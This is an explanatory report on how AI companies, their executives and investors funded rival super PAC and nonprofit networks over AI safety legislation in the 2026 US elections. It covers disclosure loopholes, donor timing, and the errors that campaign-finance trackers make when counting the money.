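# Indirect Political Spending by AI Developers and Its Effect on Safety Legislation

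## How companies and executives can spend on politics without giving to candidates

Indirect political spending is money that people or companies use to influence elections or policy through groups outside a candidate's campaign. Most of it has had no legal limit in the United States since 2010. During the 2026 elections, AI companies, their executives and their investors put well over $100 million into two rival networks of political groups. The network around Leading the Future wants light regulation of AI and one national rule, while the network around Public First wants stronger safeguards. Both bought advertising, much of which never mentioned AI.

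The two networks are fighting over who writes the rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Several states have passed or debated laws that would require those developers to take safety measures, such as testing a system for severe dangers, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Competing proposals would override the state laws with a single federal rule, which lawyers call preemption. Supporters say no company can sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents say a weak federal rule would remove the only binding duties developers have. It is hard to find out whether the money changes how legislators vote on such bills, partly because the law requires disclosure of only some of the spending.

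### The routes

Federal law bars corporations from giving money to candidates' campaigns. An executive may give each candidate $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). Primaries and general elections count separately, so the usual total is $7,000, which has little effect in a race that costs millions. A company can also set up a political action committee (PAC), but the PAC's money comes from employees, not the company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has registered one, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*.

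The other routes have no ceiling.

| Route | Who may pay | Limit, 2025–26 | What the public can see | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a candidate | Individuals and PACs, never companies | $3,500 per election from a person | Donors above $200 | Quarterly, and just before elections |
| Company PAC | Employees and a few others close to the company | $5,000 a year into the PAC; usually $5,000 per election from it to a candidate | Donors above $200, and the PAC's gifts | Monthly or quarterly in election years |
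| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions, other groups | None | Donors above $200, and spending | Monthly or quarterly in election years; large ad purchases within 48 or 24 hours |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Almost anyone | None | Spending on ads that ask for a vote; seldom the donors | Quarterly; large ad purchases within 48 or 24 hours |
| Issue ad | Almost anyone | None | Usually nothing | Within 24 hours, for some broadcast ads near an election |
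| Registered lobbying | Companies and other clients | None | Approximate spending, issues, lobbyists' names | Quarterly |

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give to candidates. It mainly makes independent expenditures, which pay for messages that call for a candidate's election or defeat and are not coordinated with any campaign. It must register within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*.

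The ban on coordination between campaigns and super PACs still lets them help each other in some ways. According to Political Law Briefing's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026), a memo by the law firm Venable, a super PAC may not buy an ad at a candidate's request or suggestion, use non-public information from the campaign about media strategy, or republish the campaign's own materials beyond a brief quote. Vendors and former employees who work for both the campaign and the super PAC can also cause a violation. But a campaign can post its preferred messages on its website, where anyone may read them. Candidates may also ask donors to give to a super PAC, as long as they ask for no more than $5,000 a year, the ordinary PAC limit.

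Foreign nationals and companies with federal contracts may not give to super PACs. The contractor ban affects several AI developers that sell to the government. It applies only to the company, whereas state rules can extend to a contractor's executives and employees, according to the law firm Covington's guide *The Six Top Compliance Mistakes by Corporations in an Election Year* (2026). So the president of an AI company with federal contracts may personally give to a super PAC. The FEC notes that the ban also doesn't cover state or local elections, and state elections choose the people who write state AI laws. Penalties can be light. The FEC fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 gift to a super PAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*.

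A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named for a section of the tax code, officially exists to promote social welfare, and it may do some election spending so long as politics is not its main activity. That limit is vague, and Congress has helped keep it vague by barring the Treasury, in recent spending laws, from issuing new rules on the subject, according to *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. The FEC does not normally treat such a group as a political committee, so the group files no general list of donors. If it spends more than $250 a year on independent expenditures, it must report them, but it names only the donors who gave at least $200 toward that spending, so someone who gives a large sum for the group's general work stays anonymous.

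Donors can set their own conditions on how their money is used. Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, and a company spokesperson said Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The public knows about the gift and the condition because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

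Registered lobbying targets the same legislators as indirect political spending but is more transparent. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs lobbyists reports each quarter roughly what it spent, which issues and bills they worked on, and which chamber or agency they contacted. It doesn't have to name the legislators they met. The Act generally doesn't cover ads that urge the public to phone a senator, even when the company that paid for them wants the same outcome as its lobbyists.

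### What two court rulings changed in 2010

Before 2010, a company that wanted to run ads for or against a federal candidate generally had to pay for them from its PAC, with voluntary donations. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, made a film about Hillary Clinton, who was then running for the Democratic presidential nomination. It wanted to pay cable companies to offer the film free, on demand, within 30 days of the 2008 primaries. It sued the FEC because it feared penalties under the ban on corporate money for such broadcasts.

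In January 2010, the Supreme Court went beyond the film at issue and struck down the ban on independent corporate political spending by five votes to four. According to the FEC's summary of *Citizens United v. FEC*, the majority held that the government may limit gifts to candidates because they can be exchanged for favors, but that independent spending does "not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption." The Court also dropped an argument it had accepted in 1990, that the government may stop corporate wealth from distorting public debate. It kept the ban on corporate gifts to candidates.

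Two months later a federal appeals court in Washington applied the same logic to donors. SpeechNow.org wanted to pool people's money for independent ads, but the law capped each person's gift at $5,000 a year. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that does nothing else, and they struck down the cap for such groups. SpeechNow planned to take money only from individuals, but that July the FEC told two other groups that they could raise unlimited sums for independent spending, which opened the way for company money. Groups of this kind became known as super PACs.

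Both courts upheld disclosure requirements, reasoning that reporting burdens speakers but does not stop anyone from speaking. The trial judge in SpeechNow, whose ruling on contribution limits the appeals court overturned, had worried, correctly in hindsight, that wealthy donors would hide behind "dubious and misleading names," according to the FEC's summary, so that viewers would not learn from an ad who had paid for it.

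The Supreme Court has since narrowed the grounds for any limit. In *NRSC v. FEC*, on June 30, 2026, it struck down the caps on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court's view is that campaign money can be restricted only to prevent an exchange of contributions for official acts, or the appearance of one, and not to prevent undue influence. So even if someone proved that outside money makes legislators more timid about AI safety bills, Congress would have no ground for capping the money without a bargain, though the proof might strengthen the case for disclosure.

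The ruling opened another route for large donors by letting national party committees spend their general funds in coordination with candidates without a cap, which super PACs remain barred from doing. A person may still give a national party committee only $44,300 a year, plus up to $132,900 for each of its special accounts for conventions, buildings and legal costs.

### Asking for a vote, or stopping just short

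Much of the law depends on whether an ad asks people to vote for or against a candidate. Lawyers call this express advocacy, and there are two tests for it. An ad meets the simpler test if it uses "magic words" such as "vote for," "elect" or "defeat." The FEC says an ad meets the broader test if reasonable people could not differ over whether it encourages them to elect or defeat a candidate, regardless of the sponsor's intent.

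A hypothetical ad that ends "Vote for Senator Smith on Tuesday" is an independent expenditure, and its sponsor must report it. An ad that praises Smith for protecting children online and ends "Call Senator Smith and say thank you" would probably also help her, but it is very likely an issue ad, which argues about a policy and leaves the viewer to draw the conclusion. Most issue ads don't have to be reported to the FEC.

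Congress tried to close part of this gap in 2002 by requiring disclosure of "electioneering communications," which are ads that name a federal candidate and run on broadcast, cable or satellite within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Once a sponsor has spent more than $10,000 on such ads in a year, it must notify the FEC within 24 hours. It must also name anyone who gave at least $1,000 for the purpose of running them. The rule doesn't cover print or the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *Federal Electioneering Communication Rules Apply Starting September 6*. The thank-you ad therefore triggers a notice if it runs on television in mid-October but not if it runs on a website, and an ad about AI policy that names no candidate never triggers one. *Money in Politics Roundup* (Petry, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a law institute that favors stricter rules,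 lists online spending among the methods that groups increasingly use to hide their funders.

### Two dollars

If an AI executive writes a large check to a super PAC, the super PAC's next report lists his name, his employer, the date and the amount. The super PAC may then pass the money to an affiliate that works only in Republican primaries and is named accordingly. Both AI networks are set up this way, with one affiliate for each party. The super PAC reports the payment and the affiliate reports the receipt, but the affiliate's filing lists the super PAC and not the executive, so a reader has to check both filings to trace the money back to him. Even then, she can't tell which ad he paid for, because his money is mixed with everyone else's.

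When the affiliate buys a television ad, it must report the purchase within 48 hours if it has spent $10,000 or more on the race. Once the election is less than 20 days away, the deadline shortens to 24 hours and the threshold falls to $1,000. The report lists the candidate, the amount and the firm that was paid, but not the affiliate's donors. If that firm hires others to make and place the ad, the public record may not identify them. The ad itself tells viewers that the affiliate paid for it, but doesn't name the executive who gave the affiliate money.

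Timing can also hide an executive's donation from people who read the filings carefully. A committee that reports quarterly files 12 days before a primary in which it is active, and that filing covers money received up to the 20th day before the vote. If the check arrives on the 15th day before the primary, the executive's name generally isn't disclosed until after the vote.

If an executive gives money to a nonprofit without instructions for its use, no public filing has to name him. The nonprofit can spend the money on online videos about the promise or danger of AI and report nothing to the FEC. If it buys an ad that asks for a vote, it reports the ad but not his name. It can also give the money to a super PAC, which would have to name the executive if he gave directly but will instead list the nonprofit as its donor. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*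 notes that super PACs must report their donors, but that the original source of the money is not necessarily disclosed. The nonprofit's tax return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027, and the public copy omits donors' names.

For most of the 2026 campaign, the FEC could not enforce these rules. It has six seats and needs four members to approve an enforcement action. It lost that quorum at the end of April 2025, after President Trump dismissed one commissioner and two others left. By December 2026 it had two members and a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them nearing the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The Senate planned to vote on December 7 on two nominees, whose confirmation would restore the quorum. Staff kept publishing campaign-finance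 reports and flagging missing data, but the commission could not penalize a committee for a false filing.

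## Campaign-finance filings: who paid and which races received the money

Four people supplied almost all the money that the Leading the Future super PACs have raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. The Public First super PACs raised less than half as much, and about four-fifths of it came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not name its donors. The filings therefore contain much more information about the people funding opposition to strict AI rules than about those funding support for them. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not name its donors either, but the network's super PACs do not list it among their main funders.

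The table below draws on two trackers, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The first is part of a project that follows technology money in politics. The second covers each super PAC separately and, according to Transformer, collects new FEC filings every six hours. The table's dates differ because super PACs report donors less often than ad purchases. Post-election reports, which cover October 15 to November 23, were due on December 3. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, filed its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) that evening. The donor figures for Public First stop at September 30, so they leave out any later gifts. Leading the Future's totals may also rise once the trackers add its last report.

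| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25M each (Aug. 2025 and Feb. 2026); Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5M each (Sept. 2025) | Public First Action, $24.3M; Anthropic staff, $3.4M (both to Sept. 30, 2026) |
| Raised from outside the super PACs | About $75.9M (early Dec. 2026) | About $29.7M (Sept. 30, 2026) |
| Independent expenditures | $37.6M (early Dec. 2026) | $26.4M (Dec. 1, 2026) |
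| For Democrats | $10.6M (early Dec. 2026) | $17.9M (Dec. 1, 2026) |
| For Republicans | $18.8M (early Dec. 2026) | $7.0M (Dec. 1, 2026) |
| Against Democrats | $8.2M (early Dec. 2026) | $0 (Dec. 1, 2026) |
| Against Republicans | $0 (early Dec. 2026) | $1.4M (Dec. 1, 2026) |
| Largest races | Against Alex Bores, $8.2M; for Darline Graham, $5.2M; for Jesse Jackson Jr., $1.4M (early Dec. 2026) | For Alex Bores, $15.0M; for Valerie Foushee, $1.6M; for Carlos De La Cruz, $1.5M (Dec. 1, 2026) |
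| Source | Citation Needed | Transformer |

Citation Needed puts the Leading the Future network's receipts at $80.8 million, but the gifts it lists add up to $75.9 million. The difference almost exactly matches a $5 million transfer from the lead super PAC to its affiliate Think Big, which the higher total seems to count twice. The Public First figure leaves out similar transfers, totaling $4.35 million, from its lead super PAC to its two affiliates.

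### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, modeled on Fairshake, the network that cryptocurrency companies built for the 2024 elections. The two networks share a strategist. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, describes how Fairshake built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and spent freely on allies and possible allies in both parties.

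Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesperson, said its money was for "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) instead describes the spending as an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on August 22, 2025, and again on February 11, 2026. The Brockmans gave $25 million on September 12, 2025, and, according to the Brennan Center, another $25 million to MAGA Inc. that month. The four largest donors account for about 99 percent of the total. Among the smaller donors, Ron Conway, who founded the investment firm SV Angel, gave $500,000 to Think Big, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 to the lead super PAC.

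OpenAI itself does not appear among the donors. Trackers can give the opposite impression because they group gifts by the donor's employer. Citation Needed, for example, counts the Brockmans' $25 million under an AI company. This grouping also makes gifts by Anthropic's staff look like gifts by Anthropic. An executive may well act in the company's interest, but the law treats individual and corporate donors differently.

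Leading the Future, the lead super PAC, has sent most of the money it has paid out to its own affiliates. Its first report to the FEC (Leading the Future, 2026) listed $50.3 million received and $11.0 million paid out between August 15 and December 31, 2025. The next report, for January to March 2026, listed another $25.2 million received and $13.4 million paid out, which left it with $51.1 million. According to Transformer, it sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission in December and again in February. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) adds $3 million for American Mission Florida, a state-level committee. Those transfers total $23 million of the $24.4 million it paid out by the end of March. It sent its two main affiliates another $10 million each in the second quarter.

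Think Big spends in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. By October 14, Think Big had received $24.5 million from Leading the Future and $500,000 from all other sources.

The network has claimed much more money than its super PACs have reported. It said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS (2026). By April the claimed total had grown to more than $140 million, while the lead super PAC had reported $75.5 million. The rest may have gone to Build American AI, or it may include unpaid pledges. Andreessen and Horowitz's second $25 million, for example, arrived after the network had announced the $125 million.

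### Where Leading the Future spent

Half of the network's $37.6 million supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent paid for ads against Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-wrote AI regulation that his state adopted and then ran for Congress as a Democrat. The network reported no spending against any other candidate across 50 races.

According to Transformer's figures, Think Big spent most of its $10.6 million for Democrats on current and former members of Congress. About $5.9 million supported eleven sitting members, including Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle of New York, Greg Stanton of Arizona and Jimmy Panetta of California, with between $290,000 and $1.1 million spent on each. Another $3.7 million supported three former members trying to return, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois and Ben McAdams in Utah. Only about $1 million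 supported newcomers.

American Mission spent $16.3 million, all of it for Republicans. It spent $1.2 million supporting Julia Letlow for the Senate in Louisiana. By early March it had spent $991,000 on Chris Gober's campaign for a Texas House seat, according to *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, an independent tracker.

The network's largest spending in support of a candidate was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, the Republican nominee for the Senate in South Carolina. American Mission had earlier spent $374,286 to support Lindsey Graham for the same seat, according to Citation Needed. About $2.5 million of the money for Darline Graham came from Building the Future, a super PAC that the network created to support candidates who favor data centers. Building the Future began running ads only in mid-October, and Transformer lists no other race in which it spent money. It had reported raising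 nothing by September 30, so voters in South Carolina had little chance to learn who paid for its ads before they voted.

Elsewhere the network spent cautiously in the fall. Sledge compared FEC records with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and that the network still had $34 million in cash. Sledge attributes the restraint to public anger over data centers and jobs. That is plausible, but the network may also have preferred to spend on likely winners, since most of its general-election money went to safe seats.

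### Public First and Anthropic's conditions

Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, founded the nonprofit Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. Under it, the super PAC Public First collects money and passes it on, Jobs and Democracy PAC spends mainly for Democrats, and Defending Our Values spends for Republicans. Carson runs Jobs and Democracy PAC and Stewart runs Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

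Public First Action says it supports AI safeguards. According to *Public First Action*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the group, it opposes preemption of state AI laws and supports controls on advanced AI chips. Citation Needed notes that some critics think Anthropic is backing rules that would help its own business. Leading the Future's donors also have a business interest in the rules they want, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and Brockman helps run one.

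Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026. On July 22, Reuters reported that the company would donate $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. Because the report came five months after the first announcement, this looks like a second gift, which would bring Anthropic's total to $40 million.

Accounts differ on what the condition on Anthropic's money forbids. The company's spokesperson mentioned only federal elections, but a spokesman for the political group said the gift could pay only for educating the public about AI policy and not for political purposes, according to a July news article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted. Sledge writes simply that the money cannot go to elections. A ban that covers only federal elections would let the group spend Anthropic's money on state races.

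By June 30, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's announced gift made up at most a quarter of that total, and the public doesn't know who gave most of the rest.

The super PACs' filings show that by September 30 the nonprofit Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to the Public First super PAC. If the group kept to Anthropic's condition, all $24.3 million came from other donors, whom it has not named. Transformer made the same calculation in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* earlier in the campaign, when the total was at least $5.5 million. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors.

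Even with the condition, Anthropic's money can help the election work indirectly. If the company pays for the nonprofit's public education, the nonprofit can send more of its other donors' money to super PACs. FEC filings cannot show whether Public First Action did this.

Anthropic's staff gave to the super PACs in their own names, and the company's condition does not apply to those gifts. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and the researcher Peter Lofgren gave about $1 million. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research, gave $600,000 across the three committees, Shauna Kravec gave $500,000 and Nicholas Joseph gave $250,000. One smaller gift brings the staff total to $3.36 million. Employees of competitors also gave. Transformer lists $250,000 from Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind, and Todor Markov, whose filings name Meta's superintelligence lab as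 his employer, gave $50,000 to each of the two affiliates.

### How late the names appeared

Between June 8 and June 11, four Anthropic employees gave the Public First super PAC a total of $2.15 million. On June 12, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then spending heavily to help Bores in the June 23 Democratic primary. Given the timing, the employees' money very likely paid for ads in that race.

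Voters could not have traced this before the primary because Public First (2026) did not file its report for April through June until July 15, three weeks after the vote. Amodei's May 4 gift became public in the same report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

Leading the Future's donors benefited from a similar delay. Andreessen and Horowitz made their second round of gifts on February 11, and the super PAC reported them on April 15, after its affiliates had spent money in the March primaries in Texas and Illinois. The delay hid less in this case because the super PAC had reported the two men's first $25 million at the end of January. Voters could have found out who the network's main backers were, but not how much they had just added.

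### Where Public First spent

Public First's network had spent $26.4 million on 16 candidates by December 1, 57 percent of it on Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.0 million on him and $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina. It spent much less on the other Democrats it supported, Brian Poindexter, Colin Allred and Bob Brooks. The only candidate it opposed was Gabe Evans, a Republican, and it spent $599,445 against him.

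Defending Our Values spread $7.9 million more evenly. It supported eight Republicans, with the largest sums going to Carlos De La Cruz in Texas ($1.49 million), Celeste Maloy in Utah ($999,000) and Rhett Marques in Alabama ($960,000), according to Transformer. It also spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing his rival Daniel Franzese in a Republican contest for a Florida House seat.

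The two networks sometimes supported the same candidate. Defending Our Values spent $808,341 to support Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. American Mission (2026), from the network that wants lighter regulation, reported a $101,980 purchase in support of Hern that June. A network's support therefore doesn't reliably show where a candidate stands on AI safety. Each network had its own reasons for helping Hern, which may have included being on good terms with a likely senator.

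American Mission's payment for Hern went to Summit Ridge Media Group, a firm in Reno, Nevada. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group that favors stricter campaign-finance rules, has complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big unlawfully hide whom they really pay by sending nearly all their payments through shell companies.

### The fight over one House seat

Both networks put more money into the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district than into any other race. Transformer's figures show $15.0 million for Bores and $8.2 million against him, a total of $23.2 million. Sledge's total is $21.3 million, and the trackers' methods explain some of the difference. By either count, that is about a third of what the two networks spent on federal candidates in 2026.

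Early spending on Bores's race was small. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported $188,700 for him on February 27, and Think Big reported three purchases against him on March 2 totaling about $317,000, according to Transformer. By early March, Leading the Future's network had spent $11.3 million across all its races, almost four times Public First's $3.0 million. By the end of June, Leading the Future's network had spent more than $24 million and Public First about $20 million. Spending in support of Bores accounts for most of Public First's increase.

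Leading the Future had far more money, but its opponents outspent it by almost two to one in the race that both sides treated as most important. Leading the Future's network spent about $29 million on the other candidates, while Public First's spent about $11 million.

Public First also had smaller reserves than Leading the Future. Its two spending committees and its lead super PAC together had about $1.8 million in cash on September 30, although the nonprofit could send them more. Leading the Future had tens of millions in reserve at the end of October.

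### Meta and other groups

Meta set up its own committees for state elections, which report to state authorities and so do not appear in trackers that rely on FEC data. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, from the same independent tracker as the March figures above, lists four of these committees. Two of them, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, work on state races and had spent a combined $1.9 million by late June. Most of that was spent before the March primaries, since the total had reached $1.6 million by March 6.

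The tracker lists the other two committees, American Tech Excellence and META California, at $45 million and $20 million, and in June it described both as dormant. Meta had set aside about $65 million for state politics in these two committees and spent roughly 3 percent as much through the two active ones. The reserve was nearly as large as the total the Leading the Future super PACs raised from their donors. Meta may have spent some of it between June and November.

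State races are cheaper than federal ones, so the sums Meta spent could matter more than their size suggests. The tracker recorded Making Our Tomorrow adding $66,000 across four Illinois races on March 5. A super PAC might spend that much on one small ad purchase in a congressional primary.

There is less public record of Innovation Council Action's spending than of any of these groups'. According to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, Trump's allies saw Leading the Future's support for Democrats as a problem, even though Andreessen and Brockman had also given to Trump, and saw the new group as a solution. As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Innovation Council Action need not publish its totals until it files its annual tax return, so the $100 million in the article's title reflects the group's ambitions rather than its reported spending.

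AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 29, 2026). The total includes gifts from Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz's founders. The two networks' super PACs reported about $80 million from named donors, less than half that total.

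## Money the filings do not show, and how to estimate it

Part of the gap between Campaign Legal Center's $180 million figure and the $80 million from named donors is money that does not have to appear in any federal filing. Another part may come from how the money was counted. Published totals for AI political money differ by tens of millions of dollars because compilers include different committees, classify donors differently and sometimes count the same payment twice.

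### How the trackers work and where they slip

Transformer's tracker and Tech Influence Watch, the Citation Needed project behind many of the earlier figures, use the FEC's public data. Their makers choose a list of committees, download what those committees received and spent, match the donors to companies and add up the results. OpenSecrets, an older nonprofit database, covers all federal campaigns in much the same way. It groups gifts by the donor's employer and includes gifts from the donor's close relatives in the employer's total.

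Trackers use their own judgment to decide which committees to count. Molly White adds companies and people to Tech Influence Watch by hand as they turn up in filings or news reports, according to *Colophon*, her notes on how she runs it. Transformer describes its own list as a curated set of PACs with known ties to the AI industry. A new or obscure group stays out of the totals until someone notices it. A count of the two networks alone would leave out the $370,000 that two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back, reported spending for Alex Bores in the last week before his primary, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*.

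Employer matching depends on what donors write on a form. Leading the Future's first report to the FEC has "information requested" where Anna Brockman's employer should be, so a program that searched for "OpenAI" would find her husband's $12.5 million and miss hers. Employer matching can also credit a company with money it had nothing to do with. Todor Markov's gifts to Public First's affiliates are counted under Meta because he works there, although nothing suggests that Meta had a part in them.

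Almost all of Think Big's money came from Leading the Future, so adding the two committees' receipts counts that money twice. Partnership gifts can also be counted twice. On August 22, 2025, A16Z Capital Management, the management company of Andreessen Horowitz, paid Leading the Future $25 million. Under FEC rules, a partnership's gift also counts as a gift from its partners, so the super PAC's report lists the same $25 million again as $12.5 million from each founder, which does not add to the total.

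Campaign Legal Center made this mistake in a complaint it filed in May 2026. The complaint lists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as giving Leading the Future $25 million each and their firm as giving another $50 million, which brings the total from all donors to $125.1 million. The filings support $75.1 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, also gives $125 million for the same donors and cites FEC filings. By coincidence, the network said it raised $125 million in 2025, including money raised by its nonprofits, so the mistaken total appears to be confirmed. If Campaign Legal Center's later estimate of $180 million uses the same addition, it is $50 million too high.

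Amended and repeated filings cause smaller errors. A committee reports an ad purchase in a 24-hour or 48-hour notice, often with an estimated price, then reports it again in its regular filing, and may amend either document. Transformer's software replaces old versions with new ones, but some lines are ambiguous even to a human reader. Jobs and Democracy PAC's filings list four digital ad purchases for Bores of exactly $294,142 each on June 15 and five of $114,285 each on June 16. The committee may have split a budget evenly among several outlets, or it may have reported the same purchase more than once. Transformer puts the PAC's total for Bores at $15.0 million, while Citation Needed put it at $13.2 million in October. Later ads cannot explain the difference, because the primary was long over by then, but different handling of repeated lines might.

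### Whose money counts

How much of this money came from AI developers depends on which donors are counted. The narrowest definition counts only payments from a company's own accounts. A wider one adds gifts from executives, staff and their spouses, and the widest also adds gifts from investors. The table applies all three definitions to the super PACs in both networks, and each row includes the one above it.

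| Definition | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Company funds only | $0.1M | $0 |
| Plus executives and staff | $25.1M | $3.7M |
| Plus investors | $75.9M | $3.7M |
| All money from outside the super PACs | $75.9M | $29.7M |

Leading the Future's total grows from $100,000, a single gift from Perplexity, to $75.9 million. The filings therefore don't support the claim that OpenAI funded the network or the claim that AI companies had little to do with it.

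A company's spending is also hard to separate from its owners' spending. The Andreessen Horowitz money came from the firm's account, but the law treats it as a gift from the two men. If we classified payments by sender and counted investment firms as AI companies, $50.1 million would go in the first row. It seems better to keep investors separate, because Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many kinds of technology business, and a rule that burdens the largest AI developers might help some of the smaller companies it has backed.

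For Public First, the definitions leave most of the money unclassified. Named staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gave $3.7 million, and Public First Action's unnamed donors supplied most of the rest. Some of those donors may work at AI companies or invest in them, and others may be philanthropists with no stake in the industry. The table also leaves out the $40 million that Anthropic appears to have given Public First Action, because the company barred the nonprofit from using it in federal elections. A gift from a company's own account still meets the narrowest definition, and no other AI developer has disclosed corporate gifts on that scale to either network.

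### Reconciling the published figures

Leading the Future said it had raised more than $140 million by April, almost twice what its lead super PAC had reported. Its earlier claim of $125 million is easier to check because the network also said, according to NOTUS, that it had $70 million left at the end of 2025. Its super PACs had raised about $51 million from outside donors and held about $50 million. If the $125 million and $70 million figures are right, the nonprofits and any other affiliates took in about $74 million and had about $20 million left, so they spent about $54 million in less than five months.

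The unexplained spending would be more than the network's super PACs spent on ads for and against candidates in the whole election. Spending that much is possible, since Build American AI can buy issue ads without reporting them to the FEC, but unpaid pledges are a likelier explanation for much of the gap. Treating Andreessen and Horowitz's February gifts as pledges would reduce the unexplained spending to about $29 million.

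The $37.6 million in independent expenditures is lower than the receipts mainly because the network still held about $34 million in October. Independent expenditures also leave out polling, consulting, gifts to state committees and other costs. Such costs made up about a quarter of Think Big's spending in the figures Campaign Legal Center collected last spring.

Public First's figures have the opposite problem, since its super PACs appear to have spent more than they received. In October, Tech Influence Watch showed $12.9 million raised and $23.3 million spent. It listed only $2.9 million in receipts for Jobs and Democracy PAC, while Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* shows $20.7 million by September 30. Transformer's donor list includes the nonprofit under two names, "Public First Action" with $2.65 million and "Public First Action Inc" with $12.75 million. Without the second entry and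 a $4.05 million transfer from the lead super PAC, the remaining donors add up to $2.9 million, so Tech Influence Watch seems to have treated most of the nonprofit's money as an internal transfer. With that money restored, the three super PACs had raised $29.7 million from outside, enough to cover the $26.4 million they reported spending on ads.

### What never reaches the FEC

Even an accurate total of the filings leaves out money that the law does not require anyone to report to the FEC. Nonprofits account for the largest share. The super PAC Leading the Future reported giving $500,000 to the nonprofit Build American AI in October 2025, but its filing does not show what the nonprofit bought with the money. Campaign Legal Center's complaint cites a Wired report that Build American AI has paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. Payments like these need not appear in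 any FEC report.

White's site also omits state campaign finance, which each state publishes in its own database and format. Campaign Legal Center searched Florida's records and found that Leading the Future was the only contributor to American Mission Florida, a committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor. A federal tracker can record the $3 million that Leading the Future sent to Florida, but not the ads that the money bought there.

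Donors can also stay hidden until after the vote, as Building the Future's did in South Carolina. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* accuses Lead Left, a super PAC outside both AI networks, of timing its activity so that its donors stayed hidden until after the primaries it tried to influence. The Center concedes that the timing is legal.

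### The complaint about two Delaware companies

A committee must name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had evaded this rule. Think Big had spent $6,715,802, and 96.8 percent of it went to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had spent $4,366,188, and 94.4 percent of it went to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both LLCs registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025. Neither LLC has a website, and their addresses are rented mailboxes in Sparks and Reno, Nevada.

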